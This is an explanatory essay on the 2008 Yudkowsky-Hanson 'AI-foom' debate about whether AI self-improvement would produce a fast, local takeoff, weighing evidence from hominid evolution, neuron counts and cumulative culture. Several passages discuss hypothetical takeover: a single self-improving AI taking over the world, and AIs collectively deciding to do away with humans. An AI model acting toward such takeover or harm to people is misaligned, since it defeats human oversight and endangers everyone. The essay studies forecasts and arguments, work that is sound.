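# The 2008 argument for a fast, local AI takeoff, and Robin Hanson's replies

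## What Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about in 2008

In 2008 two bloggers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, argued in public about how artificial intelligence would pass from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition known as the takeoff. Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, thought the takeoff would probably be very fast and would happen inside a single project. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, also expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but across the whole economy. The exchange is usually called the AI-foom debate, after "foom", a slang word for a very fast takeoff.

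The debate took place on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky posted daily from August 2007 to May 2009. Their first exchange was on 23 June 2008, when Yudkowsky set out his view of AI and history and Hanson replied. Both men were about to travel, and they left the matter there until the autumn. Hanson reopened it on 12 November with a thought experiment about a company whose tools improve its own tools. Some fifty posts followed, including a few guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. The last post in the main series, Yudkowsky's "Not Taking Over the World", is dated 15 December in the archive at GreaterWrong, a mirror of the forum LessWrong.

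Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again on stage in June 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. MIRI then collected the posts, a transcript of the debate, a summary by the researcher Kaj Sotala and a long technical paper by Yudkowsky in a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both men later returned to the subject. LessWrong Wiki's page of the same name also lists a 2014 post by Hanson and a 2017 exchange about AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

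Yudkowsky claimed that AI would probably undergo a "fast, local increase in capability", a statement quoted in the later essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. The resulting AI would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take people decades, probably including machinery that builds objects atom by atom.

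When Hanson wrote as if Yudkowsky had invented the idea of an "intelligence explosion", Yudkowsky said that I. J. Good, a British mathematician, had proposed it first. In an intelligence explosion, a smart mind makes itself smarter, and the smarter mind then does the same again. Good's paper, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", dates from 1965. Hanson replied that earlier accounts had been hand-wavy by the standards economists apply to arguments about growth, and asked for the best available version so that he could criticise it. Yudkowsky spent much of the debate trying to supply one.

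### History as a record of optimisation

Yudkowsky began with the idea of an optimisation process, meaning anything that finds rare, good designs in a large space of possible ones. He gave the example of a car. Randomly rearranging its parts would almost never produce something that travels, so the car is a very improbable object for a person who wants to travel. Optimisation processes routinely produce such improbable objects. One is natural selection, whose standard is success at replicating, and another is human thought, which has a more complicated set of standards.

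He then distinguished the object level from the meta level. The object level is the things a process improves, such as cats, bridges and theories of gravity, and the meta level is the process that improves them. In biology the object level is much more complicated, since a cat's anatomy is far more complex than the mutation, recombination and reproduction that produced it. Cats and butterflies also did not change how that process works. Yudkowsky made exceptions for cells, DNA and sexual recombination, each of which changed how selection itself works, and he noted that biologists organise the history of life around such events.

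Human beings added a second process. Other animals learn too, but what a cat learns is lost when it dies. People pass skills on through language and writing, so their designs accumulate, and they design a far wider range of things than bees or beavers do. But their brains have the same parts as those of the first farmers. Yudkowsky called this a protected level, meaning a part of the process that stays the same while its products accumulate. Writing and the scientific method do improve human thinking, but in his view only shallowly. For example, the first person to state Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, did not become a perfect Bayesian reasoner by doing so.

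Yudkowsky argued that progress on Earth has sped up because one discovery opens the way to others, while the minds making them have stayed much the same. He compared this to someone leaping from island to island, where good islands tend to lie next to better ones, "but the jumper doesn't change its legs."

An AI able to rewrite its own source code would be in a different position. The machine code, and ultimately the laws of physics, would still be fixed, but neither does any designing. Every part of the system that searches for improvements could itself be improved, so the designs it produced would make it better at producing further designs. A weak AI would gain nothing from this, since it could no more redesign itself than a chimpanzee can. Past some level of ability, the curve of progress over time would look nothing like the past.

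Yudkowsky himself raised the objection that each further step in intelligence might take exponentially more effort than the last. He answered that natural selection had pushed on the human lineage at a roughly constant rate, and that the later steps towards human intelligence did not seem to have taken exponentially longer. This evidence covers only one lineage under one blind process, and he described the whole argument as analogy, good at best for qualitative predictions. He did not think every invention would lead to a fast takeoff. If the next major invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points, he could believe that the world economy would start doubling every seven years or so, because the basic structure would still be in place.

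Hanson named this theory "meta-level determinism" and tried to test it. On his reading, the largest accelerations should come with a new dominant optimisation process, smaller ones with changes to the meta level of an existing process, and the smallest with object-level discoveries. He considered five dramatic events in the fossil record, from the first cells 3.8 billion years ago to the first many-celled animals 0.6 billion years ago. Perhaps two of these were meta-level changes, and none was a new dominant optimisation process. He admitted that the fossil record is poor and relied more on the better-documented cases of farming and industry. He also argued that the ability to change one's own meta level need not bring the wisdom to change it usefully.

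Yudkowsky protested that Hanson had overinterpreted him. In a post of 21 November he argued that population and output are bad measures of what a meta-level change does. A new kind of wolf that burns 10% more energy and hunts 20% better will displace the old kind, yet the same territory may then support fewer wolves. He wanted to measure how quickly new adaptations replace old ones, which fossils rarely show. The point about wolves is sound, but it means that historical evidence can hardly contradict his theory and so gives it little support. Hanson had already asked why anyone should expect a future meta-level change to cause a speed-up if past speed-ups had no clear connection with such changes.

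Their disagreement rested on a difference about method. Yudkowsky held that past statistics are the best guide when a problem resembles many earlier ones. When the underlying causes are new, he preferred to reason from those causes and draw only loose conclusions, and only where the evidence strongly favors one side. He gave the example of Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which was the work of human engineers. He argued that if better minds running a million times faster replaced those engineers, progress ought to speed up rather than follow the old trend. Hanson objected to framing the choice as one between surface analogy and causal insight. He said that all reasoning uses abstractions, and that thousands of researchers had spent decades checking the ones in the literature on economic growth, whereas Yudkowsky had made up his own.

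### Five reasons to expect sudden jumps

On 24 and 25 November, Yudkowsky listed five sources of discontinuity, meaning reasons a self-improving mind might advance in leaps. He called the list "somewhat ad hoc".

- Cascades, in which one improvement opens the way to a different one, and that to another. He thought that something of the kind had separated humans from chimpanzees.
- Cycles, in which a repeatable process takes its own output as its input. What matters here is the multiplication factor k, the average number of new events that each event triggers, because the process sustains itself only if k is at least 1.
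- Insight, a piece of knowledge that lowers the cost of solving a whole range of problems. Calculus is his example.
- Recursion, in which an optimisation process improves its own ability to improve. He found this the hardest of the five to discuss, because people have so little experience of redesigning their own brains.
- Magic.

By "magic", Yudkowsky meant abilities that people could not foresee or thought impossible, not anything supernatural. He asked his readers to imagine Victorians predicting the future. They would have talked of flying machines and gigantic engines, and a few visionaries might have thought of space travel or mechanical computers, but hardly anyone would have described nanotechnology. Some things that earlier people thought impossible did happen, such as turning lead into gold, which nuclear physics made possible in the twentieth century. In all these cases, both the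 predictors and the inventors were human. The gap between a wolf and a man with a gun, or between natural selection and genetic engineering, is wider than the gap between earlier and later humans.

Yudkowsky also argued that because becoming more capable helps with almost any goal, a mind smarter than its makers may well try to become more capable still. It would then look for shortcuts with more ingenuity than the people trying to forecast it, and might find larger jumps than they can picture. He concluded that forecasters should give a significant probability to kinds of developments they did not foresee, not just to expected ones coming early, such as nanotechnology arriving 50% sooner.

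It is reasonable to think that such surprises would mostly favor greater ability, because a stronger mind can take any route to it that a weaker mind can see, or a better one. But this argument assumes that the stronger mind already exists and is working on the problem, so it doesn't show that such a mind will appear, or when. It also doesn't show how fast the surprises would come. The Victorians' surprises took decades to arrive, and a clever mind may still have to wait for a factory or an experiment. The argument also leaves open whether one project or many will have such minds. Yudkowsky did not rest his case on it. In the technical paper that he and Hanson reprinted, he wearily predicted that critics would call his thesis unfalsifiable because nobody can refute an appeal to the unknown, and he insisted that his argument had to stand without that appeal.

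### Flat or foom

Hanson grew tired of waiting for a direct statement of the argument and wrote one himself, in a post called "AI Go Foom". The book dates the post 10 November 2008, but it must have appeared on or after 18 November, because it opens with a sentence from Hanson's post of that day. His reconstruction has three steps.

1. A machine intelligence can rewrite all of its source code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. Other things being equal, machines are better placed to improve themselves.
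2. A mind with no arbitrary limit on its capacity, and with self-improvement as its focus, can probably go on improving indefinitely. It improves slowly while it is stupid and faster as it gets smarter, and faster too the more of its parts it can change. So, other things being equal, it grows faster than a human brain.
3. Whatever its starting handicap, the faster grower wins in the end. If its advantage in growth rate is large enough, a single computer could go in a few days from below human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

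The argument depends mostly on the condition in the third step, and the first two steps give no number for it. The second step also compares a machine to a single human brain. To take over the world, the machine would have to outgrow billions of brains and all their tools and institutions, and perhaps other machines improving in the same way.

When asked whether this was close enough, Yudkowsky gave a different version, apologising for writing in a rush. He broke the history of optimisation into three quantities: the resources a process has, how efficiently it turns them into search, and how many good designs are within easy reach of its present ones. He proposed fitting any reasonable set of curves to the past, then applying the same curves to an AI that uses a large part of its ideas to raise its own efficiency. He said the result would be flat below a certain threshold and "foom" above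 it.

Yudkowsky illustrated feedback with a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. At constant speed *c*, the barrow covers a distance *x* = *ct* in time *t*, so its graph is a straight line. If its speed is instead proportional to the distance already covered, so that d*x*/d*t* = *ax*, the distance grows as *x*₀e^(*at*), where *x*₀ is the starting distance. This curve bends upwards, but ordinary economies also grow exponentially when they reinvest their output, so feedback alone does not give a foom. For that, *a* would have to be very large, or improvements would have to raise *a* itself. Hanson replied that Yudkowsky seemed to assume that meta-level innovations raise growth rates and object-level ones do not, and that economists pay close attention to which changes raise growth rates.

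Yudkowsky expected only two outcomes because he thought a smooth, moderate takeoff would need the curves to fall within a narrow range. He later gave an argument about time, which Sotala reports in his summary. A 2-gigahertz processor carries out about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. Neither figure is special to a machine, so an AI that improves itself to superintelligence is unlikely to need a number of steps between them. It would therefore probably take less than a week or more than a century, and in the second case a faster AI would get there first.

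Hanson found this unpersuasive, with some reason. The conclusion depends on how wide a range of durations one thinks possible. If the range runs from a minute to a thousand years, and every tenfold stretch of it is equally likely, the chance of a duration between a week and a century is a little over two-fifths, which is not small. The argument also covers only computation. If progress waits on new chips or on physical experiments, processor speed has little effect on its pace.

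### What they agreed on, and the odds

On 18 November Hanson listed the points on which he thought he and Yudkowsky agreed. Machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact and carry almost unprecedented risk, and was worth thinking about already. It would more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress so far did not strongly suggest the next few decades. Programmers might write it directly or copy human brains into software, which Hanson called emulation. Long-run trends were only suggestive, and mathematics and deep insight could be worth more than trend-fitting. Some people should be working on how to make such machines friendly. The two men differed modestly over the route. Hanson thought emulation would come first, in perhaps two to six decades, and Yudkowsky favoured direct coding.

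Hanson wrote that their largest disagreement was over the chance that a single hand-coded AI would "suddenly and without warning change from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful". He put that chance at less than 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

The second figure is Hanson's lower bound on the odds Yudkowsky would give. Later in the debate, Yudkowsky himself called a foom "likely". The first figure, Hanson's own 1%, covers only an AI transition in which a single AI, written by hand, rises suddenly and without warning. A much later comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* gives Hanson's probability of AI doom as under 1% and Yudkowsky's as over 99%. Those figures measure something else, because a catastrophe could come without a foom, and a foom could end well if the AI had good values.

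### How fast and how local

The debate often mixed two questions. One is how quickly AI would go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The other is whether that would happen inside one project or across the whole economy.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were closer on speed than the odds suggest. Hanson saw the past as a series of steady growth rates, broken by rare jumps to faster ones with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. From that pattern he estimated that the next jump would take a few years at most and leave the economy doubling every week to every month. Doubling every month would make the economy about 4,000 times larger in a year. He gave the pattern a half to three-quarters chance of roughly continuing. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later, slower estimate from Hanson, in which a transition of about a decade leaves the economy doubling every few months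 or faster, compared with every fifteen years today.

Hanson thought they disagreed most about locality. On 16 November he had listed factors that decide how far the best competitor in a field pulls ahead of the rest. They included how lumpy the design is, meaning how much quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, and how easily information leaks to rivals. He thought the gains from farming and industry had spread more widely than those from earlier transitions because more information leaked. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added what he called recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of its own inputs. Hanson was not sure he understood this factor.

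In Sotala's summary, Hanson objected to a local takeoff because modern innovation depends on innovation elsewhere. To leap ahead, one group would need a very powerful field of technology that advances without outside help. Yudkowsky granted that a team writing better software still has to buy chips and electricity, which limits how far its discoveries can feed back into its work. He replied that this limit weakens as a group controls more of what it needs.

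Sotala compares the limit to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a fraction *f* of a group's performance depends on some ability, and that ability becomes *n* times better, the group's performance improves by a factor of 1/[(1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*]. With *f* at 0.9 and *n* at 1,000, the group does only about ten times better, because the remaining tenth of the work still goes at the old pace. The improvement approaches a thousandfold only as *f* approaches 1.

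Speed can itself make a takeoff more local. Yudkowsky imagined several countries racing to run computer emulations of human researchers that think a thousand times faster than people. A one-day lead would then be worth almost three years of research time. If the first emulations ran at a hundredth of human speed, the same lead would be worth very little.

Hanson replied that he doubted the importance of big ideas in AI. Even if a system found twenty deep insights, each doubling its effectiveness and so letting it find the next, its power would grow about a millionfold, and he doubted that this would let one AI take over the world. He thought AI research kept reusing a few designs and that its systems lacked knowledge. He argued that if progress comes mostly from accumulating knowledge, many developers sharing standards and improvements will outpace one working alone.

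Yudkowsky replied that sharing would be hard, since an improvement written for one AI's architecture would not fit another's. He added that even if AIs did trade improvements, they would leave people behind, because nobody could install the improvements in a human brain. The AIs as a group might then find it convenient to do away with the slow and defenceless humans. Hanson thought they would hold back, because the institutions that protect people would also be keeping the peace among the AIs.

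## From chimpanzees to humans

Yudkowsky's main example of a cascade came from human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated six or seven million years ago, which is recent compared with the roughly 500 million years since complex animals became common. Yudkowsky used a figure of about 95% for the genetic material the two species share. Both make and use tools, but only humans have built up technology over generations and put people on the Moon. He reasoned that if a small change in brain design could have such large effects, a small change in an AI's design might too.

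Yudkowsky first told the story as a dialogue in *Surprised by Brains*, a post of 23 November 2008. Two observers have watched the universe up to the appearance of humans and have never seen an intelligence before. One of them, the Believer, expects brains with language to design complicated machines within centuries. The Skeptic objects that animal brains have existed for hundreds of millions of years without doing so, and that a hand axe is much less impressive than a dividing cell. The Believer, trying to be as daring as possible, predicts that a billion years from now brains will need as little as a decade to design a machine with a thousand parts.

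Even the Believer is far too cautious. Anyone who relied on the past record would have failed to predict the most important event, the rise of humans. The dialogue is less useful for predicting which new developments will have such large effects, because Yudkowsky chose his example knowing how it had turned out. The Skeptic would have been right about most new kinds of animal, which did not take over the planet.

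The Skeptic also asks why only hominids (humans and their extinct relatives) should take off. If chimpanzees share 95% of our genome, the Skeptic argues, they ought to be 95% as good at trading ideas. The Believer answers that the effort of explaining an idea to a chimpanzee outweighs anything it can offer in return. The Believer also offers several reasons why slightly better brains might achieve far more. For instance, learning may compound during childhood, or a brain may cross a threshold once it can control itself. The Believer admits that these explanations are hard to untangle.

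The next day, in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky guessed at the sequence that led to humans. Chimpanzees already have to model what other chimpanzees will do. In the human line, he suggested, this task led to better modelling of oneself, which supported recursion, the ability to put one thought inside another. Recursion made language possible, and language led to politics. In politics, people who could outwit others had an advantage, which led to sexual selection for wit. He called the guess unoriginal and added "or something", because the order of events is hard to tell from fossils. He claimed only that a series of improvements, each making the next more likely, had carried humans past chimpanzees, and that this series never started among chimpanzees.

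Natural selection makes small changes to existing designs, and each change affects which further changes are useful. For example, a mutation that was useless before language may be valuable after it. When one useful change leads to another, a lineage can evolve at a steady rate and its abilities will still seem to rise suddenly. Yudkowsky interpreted the effects of farming in the same way, since farming led to writing and specialised professions.

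He conceded that it seems very hard to predict what will cascade, that his sample size was one, and that natural selection works very differently from human thought. The single case shows that a cascade was possible from something like an ape's brain, but not how common such starting points are or whether there is another just above human ability. The cascade also took millions of years, because each useful gene had to spread through a population before others could build on it.

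### The argument from constant selection

In 2008 Yudkowsky remarked that the later steps towards human intelligence did not seem to have taken exponentially more effort than the earlier ones. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) developed this remark into an argument about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more a mind improves when it uses its present ability to improve itself. The argument is as follows.

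1. Natural selection worked in the same way throughout hominid evolution, and its pressure was roughly constant.
2. Later gains in hominid intelligence did not take much longer than earlier ones.
3. Therefore, over this range, the returns on effort spent improving a mind do not fall steeply.
4. Engineers can plan ahead, so they should find further gains no harder to achieve than natural selection did.
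5. A self-improving AI does not push at a constant rate, because its effort grows with its ability.
6. Therefore such an AI, once it can make substantial improvements to itself, will accelerate.

Whether a self-improving mind speeds up depends on the returns to effort. Let *W* be the total effort spent on improving a mind and *I* the resulting intelligence, and suppose that *I* = *W*ᵖ. Under natural selection, *W* grows at a constant rate. In a self-improving mind it grows in proportion to intelligence, so d*W*/d*t* = *cI* = *cW*ᵖ, where *c* is a constant. If *p* is 1, intelligence grows exponentially. If *p* is above 1, the equation gives infinite intelligence in a finite time. If *p* is one-half, intelligence grows linearly, so the mind keeps improving but never speeds up. To support a fast takeoff, evidence from hominids therefore has to rule out values of *p* well below 1. Even then,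 it leaves *c* unknown, and *c* determines whether an exponential rise takes hours or decades.

Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky described the graph of hominid brain size against time as straight or bending moderately upwards. But he attributed most of the difference between humans and chimpanzees to better algorithms, meaning the procedures that brains carry out. He argued that if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early hominid, had been enough to produce a human, evolution would probably have done so much sooner, since organs can change size quickly under strong selection.

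He then argued from the energy use of the human brain, which takes about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and extra thinking brought little benefit, the brain should shrink and leave the energy for other organs. Hominid brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have been worth the energy. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient lamps, for example, can increase total spending on lighting.

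Hominid brains may also have grown because more energy became available to them. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues (2014), in *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, suggested that a shortage of energy limits the number of neurons in the brains of other apes, and that human ancestors may have escaped this limit. If so, their brains could have grown even without better algorithms. The growth is still evidence that additional brain tissue was useful to hominids, but it is much weaker evidence that their algorithms kept improving.

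Yudkowsky was cautious about drawing conclusions from brain size. He noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, so selection has probably not strongly favored larger brains in recent times. Among living people, brain size correlates with measured IQ at only about 0.3, and nutrition or childhood disease may explain some of that correlation. He concluded that the path to human intelligence had not required exponential increases in hardware, which counts against theories that every further gain requires such increases.

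#### Did the pressure stay constant?

By 2013 Yudkowsky no longer thought that selection pressure on hominid brains had stayed constant. The total selection a species undergoes has mathematical limits, but selection can shift from one trait to another. Competition between humans depends more on brains than competition between scorpions does, so the pressure on hominid brains almost certainly rose. His 2008 argument also suggests this, since it holds that politics increased the reward for outwitting others.

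If the selection pressure rose, each later gain may have taken more selection than the last, and steady progress could hide falling returns. Yudkowsky replied with a result from population genetics. If a new mutation gives its bearers a fitness advantage *s*, meaning that on average they leave 1 + *s* times as many offspring as others, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. For an advantage of 3% in a population of 500,000, the chance is 6% and the time is about 875 generations. For an advantage of 0.3%, the chance falls to 0.6% and the time rises to about 8,750 generations. When the advantage from each mutation gets too small, evolution more or less stops.

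Hominid brains clearly kept evolving, so each successful mutation must have brought a worthwhile advantage. Yudkowsky argued that heavier selection should then have produced a large difference between the minds of humans and chimpanzees. One cannot consistently believe that the difference is small, that a lot of selection went into it, and that the benefit of each mutation had fallen sharply.

This is a good argument about fitness, but the AI case depends on cognition. If everyone wants the wittiest mate, a tiny improvement in wit can bring a large reward, and the reward need not shrink as further improvements get harder to find. Yudkowsky granted this for runaway sexual selection and said that anyone who thinks it occurred should lower their estimate of what the history implies for machines. Sexual selection for wit is the last link in his own chain, but he still thought that finding diminishing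 returns in the evidence would take a "baroque interpretation".

He also argued from humans' lack of close rivals in intelligence. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over the "poison niche" by being far ahead of the others. If improvements in intelligence got steadily harder, chimpanzees and other animals should have had time to catch up, and several species should now be close competitors. The argument fits the present world, but several hominid species once lived at the same time. The gap looks as wide as it does partly because the species in between died out.

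#### The problem of being the observer

Another worry is that human evolution may have been a fluke. Intelligence might be extremely unlikely to evolve, and nobody would be around to notice on the planets where it didn't. Yudkowsky discussed an analysis of this problem by Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which builds on earlier work by Hanson, and illustrated it with an example about lockpickers.

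Suppose each person in a large crowd has five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes more than five hours on average, perhaps ten hours for one and a hundred for another. A few lucky people will open all five. On average, they will have spent about as long on the ten-hour lock as on the hundred-hour lock, because anyone who spent long on either ran out of time. So in a successful history, the length of a hard step is little evidence of how hard it was.

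The same reasoning implies that hard steps should be spread fairly evenly through the available time. If there were five in four billion years, the chance that any given step took less than six million years is under 1%. The evolution of humans from apes was therefore probably not a hard step, though the origin of life or of complex cells may have been. This part of Yudkowsky's defence holds up well, since the change from ape to human does not seem to have needed extraordinary luck.

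#### From selection to engineering

Yudkowsky thought that engineers should nearly always have an easier task than natural selection. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because half-finished versions are no use to an animal, but a human can imagine the whole wheel before making it. He accepted that evolution had a long head start.

Engineers may not find the same steps easy, however. Yudkowsky considered whether people might take eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus*, a hominid of about 1.8 million years ago, and another ninety to match modern humans. He said this would astonish him, since most of the design work in a human brain is already present in a chimpanzee's. He was assuming that AI will pass through a stage like an ape or an early human, though he noted that chess programs had surpassed people without doing so. If machines gain their abilities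 in a different order, the short distance between two species is weak evidence of how long the last stage will take.

### What can cross a species boundary

Hanson questioned the relevance of the chimpanzee case to a *local* takeoff. In a comment under *Surprised by Brains*, he pointed out that useful genes rarely pass between species. Once the ancestors of humans had the key brain innovations, chimpanzees could not copy them, and the innovations could spread only as humans did. Within the human species, inventions have also spread by imitation and communication. Different languages and rival standards slow this spread, but enough leaks out to limit the first inventor's advantage. Hanson therefore asked what barrier would stop future innovations from spreading in the same way.

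Yudkowsky said he was shocked that Hanson wanted to apply ordinary ideas about productivity to improvements in the brain. He thought the barrier was obvious, since nobody could install an AI's "improved cortical algorithm" in a human brain. He argued that any technology able to do so would also let the AI build a much better brain from scratch with the same resources. People today could move human genes into chimpanzees, he added, but only because of a large technological lead.

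Hanson answered that this was the point he had been waiting for Yudkowsky to argue clearly. He asked why one AI's innovations would not soon spread to other AIs, and why an unfriendly AI would go to war instead of using its innovations to trade.

Yudkowsky and Hanson were talking about different barriers. Yudkowsky gave a good reason why humans might end up in the position of the chimpanzees. Hanson was asking about the gap between the leading AI and the next one, which a barrier between AIs and people does not widen. If AIs can learn from one another, they may leave humans behind together without any one project getting far ahead.

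Yudkowsky returned to the question in his 2013 paper, asking why the country with the most knowledge has not moved further and further ahead if knowledge brings increasing returns. He answered that knowledge crosses borders, so China could import what others had already worked out and grow at about 8% a year while Australia grew at 3%. Hominids did keep moving ahead of chimpanzees because their innovations stayed in their own gene pool. He then described the conditions for an extremely local takeoff. AI designs would differ so much that a project would find it easier to relearn a lesson from raw data than to copy it from a rival's system. There would be few leading projects, they would keep most of their research secret, and the decisive improvement would be one nobody else had.

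These claims are about how AI projects are organised and how alike their systems are, so evolution cannot settle them. Human evolution is an example of what happens when innovations do not spread to competitors, and Hanson could accept that example without accepting that AI will resemble it.

### Neurons, toddlers and shared culture

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that humans are far more capable than chimpanzees mainly because each human brain runs better algorithms. Research on brains and behaviour gives two other explanations, one based on the number of neurons and the other on learning from other people.

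Brain volume is a misleading measure for comparing distantly related species because some animals pack their neurons more tightly than others. The African elephant has a much larger brain than a human, but its cerebral cortex, the outer layer involved in perception and planning, has only about a third as many neurons, according to *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel et al., 2014). The table combines that paper's figures with the human average from *The uniqueness of the human brain* (2024), a review.

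| Animal | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|
| Macaques and baboons | 1–3 billion |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion |
| Chimpanzee | about 8 billion |
| Gorilla and orangutan | about 9 billion |
| Human | about 16 billion |

On these figures, the human cortex has about twice as many neurons as a chimpanzee's. The whole human brain has about three times as many as a gorilla's or an orangutan's, according to another review, *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues found that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. It stands out only in its total number of neurons. Some researchers think this number may be enough to explain human abilities.

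That would change the lesson for AI, because better algorithms would have mattered less than Yudkowsky thought, and adding hardware to a working design would have mattered more. Yudkowsky did allow that an AI might take off this way if someone ran a promising design on vastly more computing power.

Neuron counts probably aren't the whole explanation, though. The number in the cortex rose threefold to eightfold from monkeys to chimpanzees and only twofold from chimpanzees to humans, yet the second rise came with a far greater change in what the species could do. Counts also vary widely among humans. Three studies covered by the 2024 review found human averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion, and the lowest individual count, 7.2 billion, is below the estimate for chimpanzees. Some of that spread must come from differences in method, but nobody has suggested that people with the lowest counts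 have the mental abilities of apes.

Human and chimpanzee brains are also organised differently. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* (2014) reports that the prefrontal cortex, which is important in planning, makes up nearly 30% of the human neocortex and 17% of the chimpanzee's. So Yudkowsky may be right that design matters, but we cannot tell from the available counts how much of the gap it explains.

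In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same battery of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks tested understanding of the physical world, such as space, quantities and causes, and others tested social skills, such as learning from another individual and understanding what someone intends. Children and chimpanzees both got 68% of the physical tasks right, but the children did far better than both apes on the social tasks. The researchers concluded that skill at learning from others, rather than simply more general intelligence, sets young children apart.

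The test is informative but not conclusive. Children of that age have many years of development ahead of them, while the chimpanzees were on average ten years old. Humans ran the sessions, which gave the children the advantage of dealing with their own species. In *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020), ravens did about as well as great apes on a similar set of tasks, so equal scores may not mean that two species have equal minds.

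Yudkowsky's chain starts with modelling others, an ability in which apes and humans do seem to differ. In *Reading wild minds* (2017), seven species of non-human primate played simple competitive games against human opponents, and researchers estimated how deeply each animal reasoned about its opponent from its sequence of choices. Skill rose with a species' brain volume but had no clear relation to the size of its social groups, and there was a gap between the great apes and humans. This fits the idea that better models of other minds mattered. It fits less well with the common idea that living in large groups created the pressure for them, though seven species is a small sample.

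A more recent hypothesis, proposed by Kliesch in 2025 and discussed later that year in Moore's *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, traces the difference to infancy. Human babies develop mentally well before they can move about, so they spend their first year watching their caregivers, while young chimpanzees can explore alone. These early habits of attention may persist, leaving humans much more disposed to learn from one another. Moore, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, called the hypothesis elegant. If it's correct, part of the human advantage began with a change in the timing of growth, which is hard to describe as a better cortical algorithm.

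#### How culture accumulates

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and others go further and attribute much of the gap to cumulative culture. On this account, individual humans are not especially good at inventing things, but they are good at copying, which lets each generation add a little to what it inherited. Henrich and others have found that larger and better-connected societies tend to have more complex sets of tools, as one would expect if technology depends on how many people share ideas.

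Evidence from chimpanzees partly supports this. *Chimpanzee material culture* describes communities with different tool-kits, some of which look like local customs, and finds that the gap in food-getting technology between chimpanzees and human foragers is "surprisingly narrow". Much of today's enormous gap has therefore built up since people lived by foraging, when human brains were already much as they are now. But chimpanzees seem not to reinvent even simple stone technology. When experimenters gave eleven untrained chimpanzees the chance to make sharp stone flakes, none did, although they seemed to understand what the task needed. Earlier experiments had succeeded with bonobos and one orangutan, but humans had raised those apes and shown them what to do.

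Small differences in how accurately skills are copied could have large effects. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *q*. The skill will then pass through a chain of 1/(1 − *q*) people on average before it is lost. Raising *q* from 0.90 to 0.95 doubles the chain from 10 people to 20, and raising it to 0.99 gives 100. Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, took this point from work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland and inferred that culture may suddenly become much more useful as a species' other abilities improve. Technology can therefore advance sharply even when brains change smoothly.

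There may also have been feedback between culture and brains. A contribution to the online review Inference describes the "cumulative cultural brain hypothesis", in which more knowledge yields more food energy, which can support larger brains and groups that can hold more knowledge. This loop leads to runaway growth only under narrow conditions. The cascade is much like the one Yudkowsky proposed, but it takes place in a whole population whose members learn from each other.

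Yudkowsky had anticipated most of this in 2013. He accepted that individual brains alone cannot explain the Moon landing, because humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better. The more of the gap population and writing explain, the less is left for better algorithms to explain. In that case the large gain might have come only once, when hominids became able to accumulate knowledge, and one could not expect an AI to repeat it by getting smarter.

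He doubted that the gain from accumulating knowledge was over. Humans communicate by slow speech, while AIs might copy themselves thousands of times and transfer whole skills, so humanity might be only 1% of the way past the threshold. He also gave a counterargument, that going from no accumulation to a little may bring a far larger gain than going from a little to a lot. But then it's odd that the printing press, which only improved on writing, seemed to bring such large gains. Nobody had measurements that could settle the question, and he admitted that it is hard to use raw records of growth to confirm or refute a claim that a gain happens only once.

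The cultural explanation weakens the inference from hominid history to a mind improving itself in isolation, because much of the evidence is then about the benefits of adding many linked minds. It doesn't rule out a local takeoff, since one project might run a great many copies of an AI and let them share everything they learn. But it doesn't make a local takeoff more likely than Hanson's version, in which the copies belong to many different owners.

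### Christiano's objection

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reply that would set the comparison aside. He argued that people will probably build slightly worse versions of a powerful AI before they build the powerful one, and that the worse versions will already transform the economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Chimpanzees look like a counterexample to his argument, because they are in a sense slightly worse humans but do not have a slightly worse industrial economy.

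Christiano answered that evolution had selected chimpanzees for success at being chimpanzees, not for doing science or making technology. These tasks overlap only a little, so simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science and technology could have gone unused. Evolution also does not select traits for their benefit to remote descendants. It acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing on their knowledge, even when the group gains enormously. When circumstances changed and the neglected skills began to increase fitness, they improved quickly.

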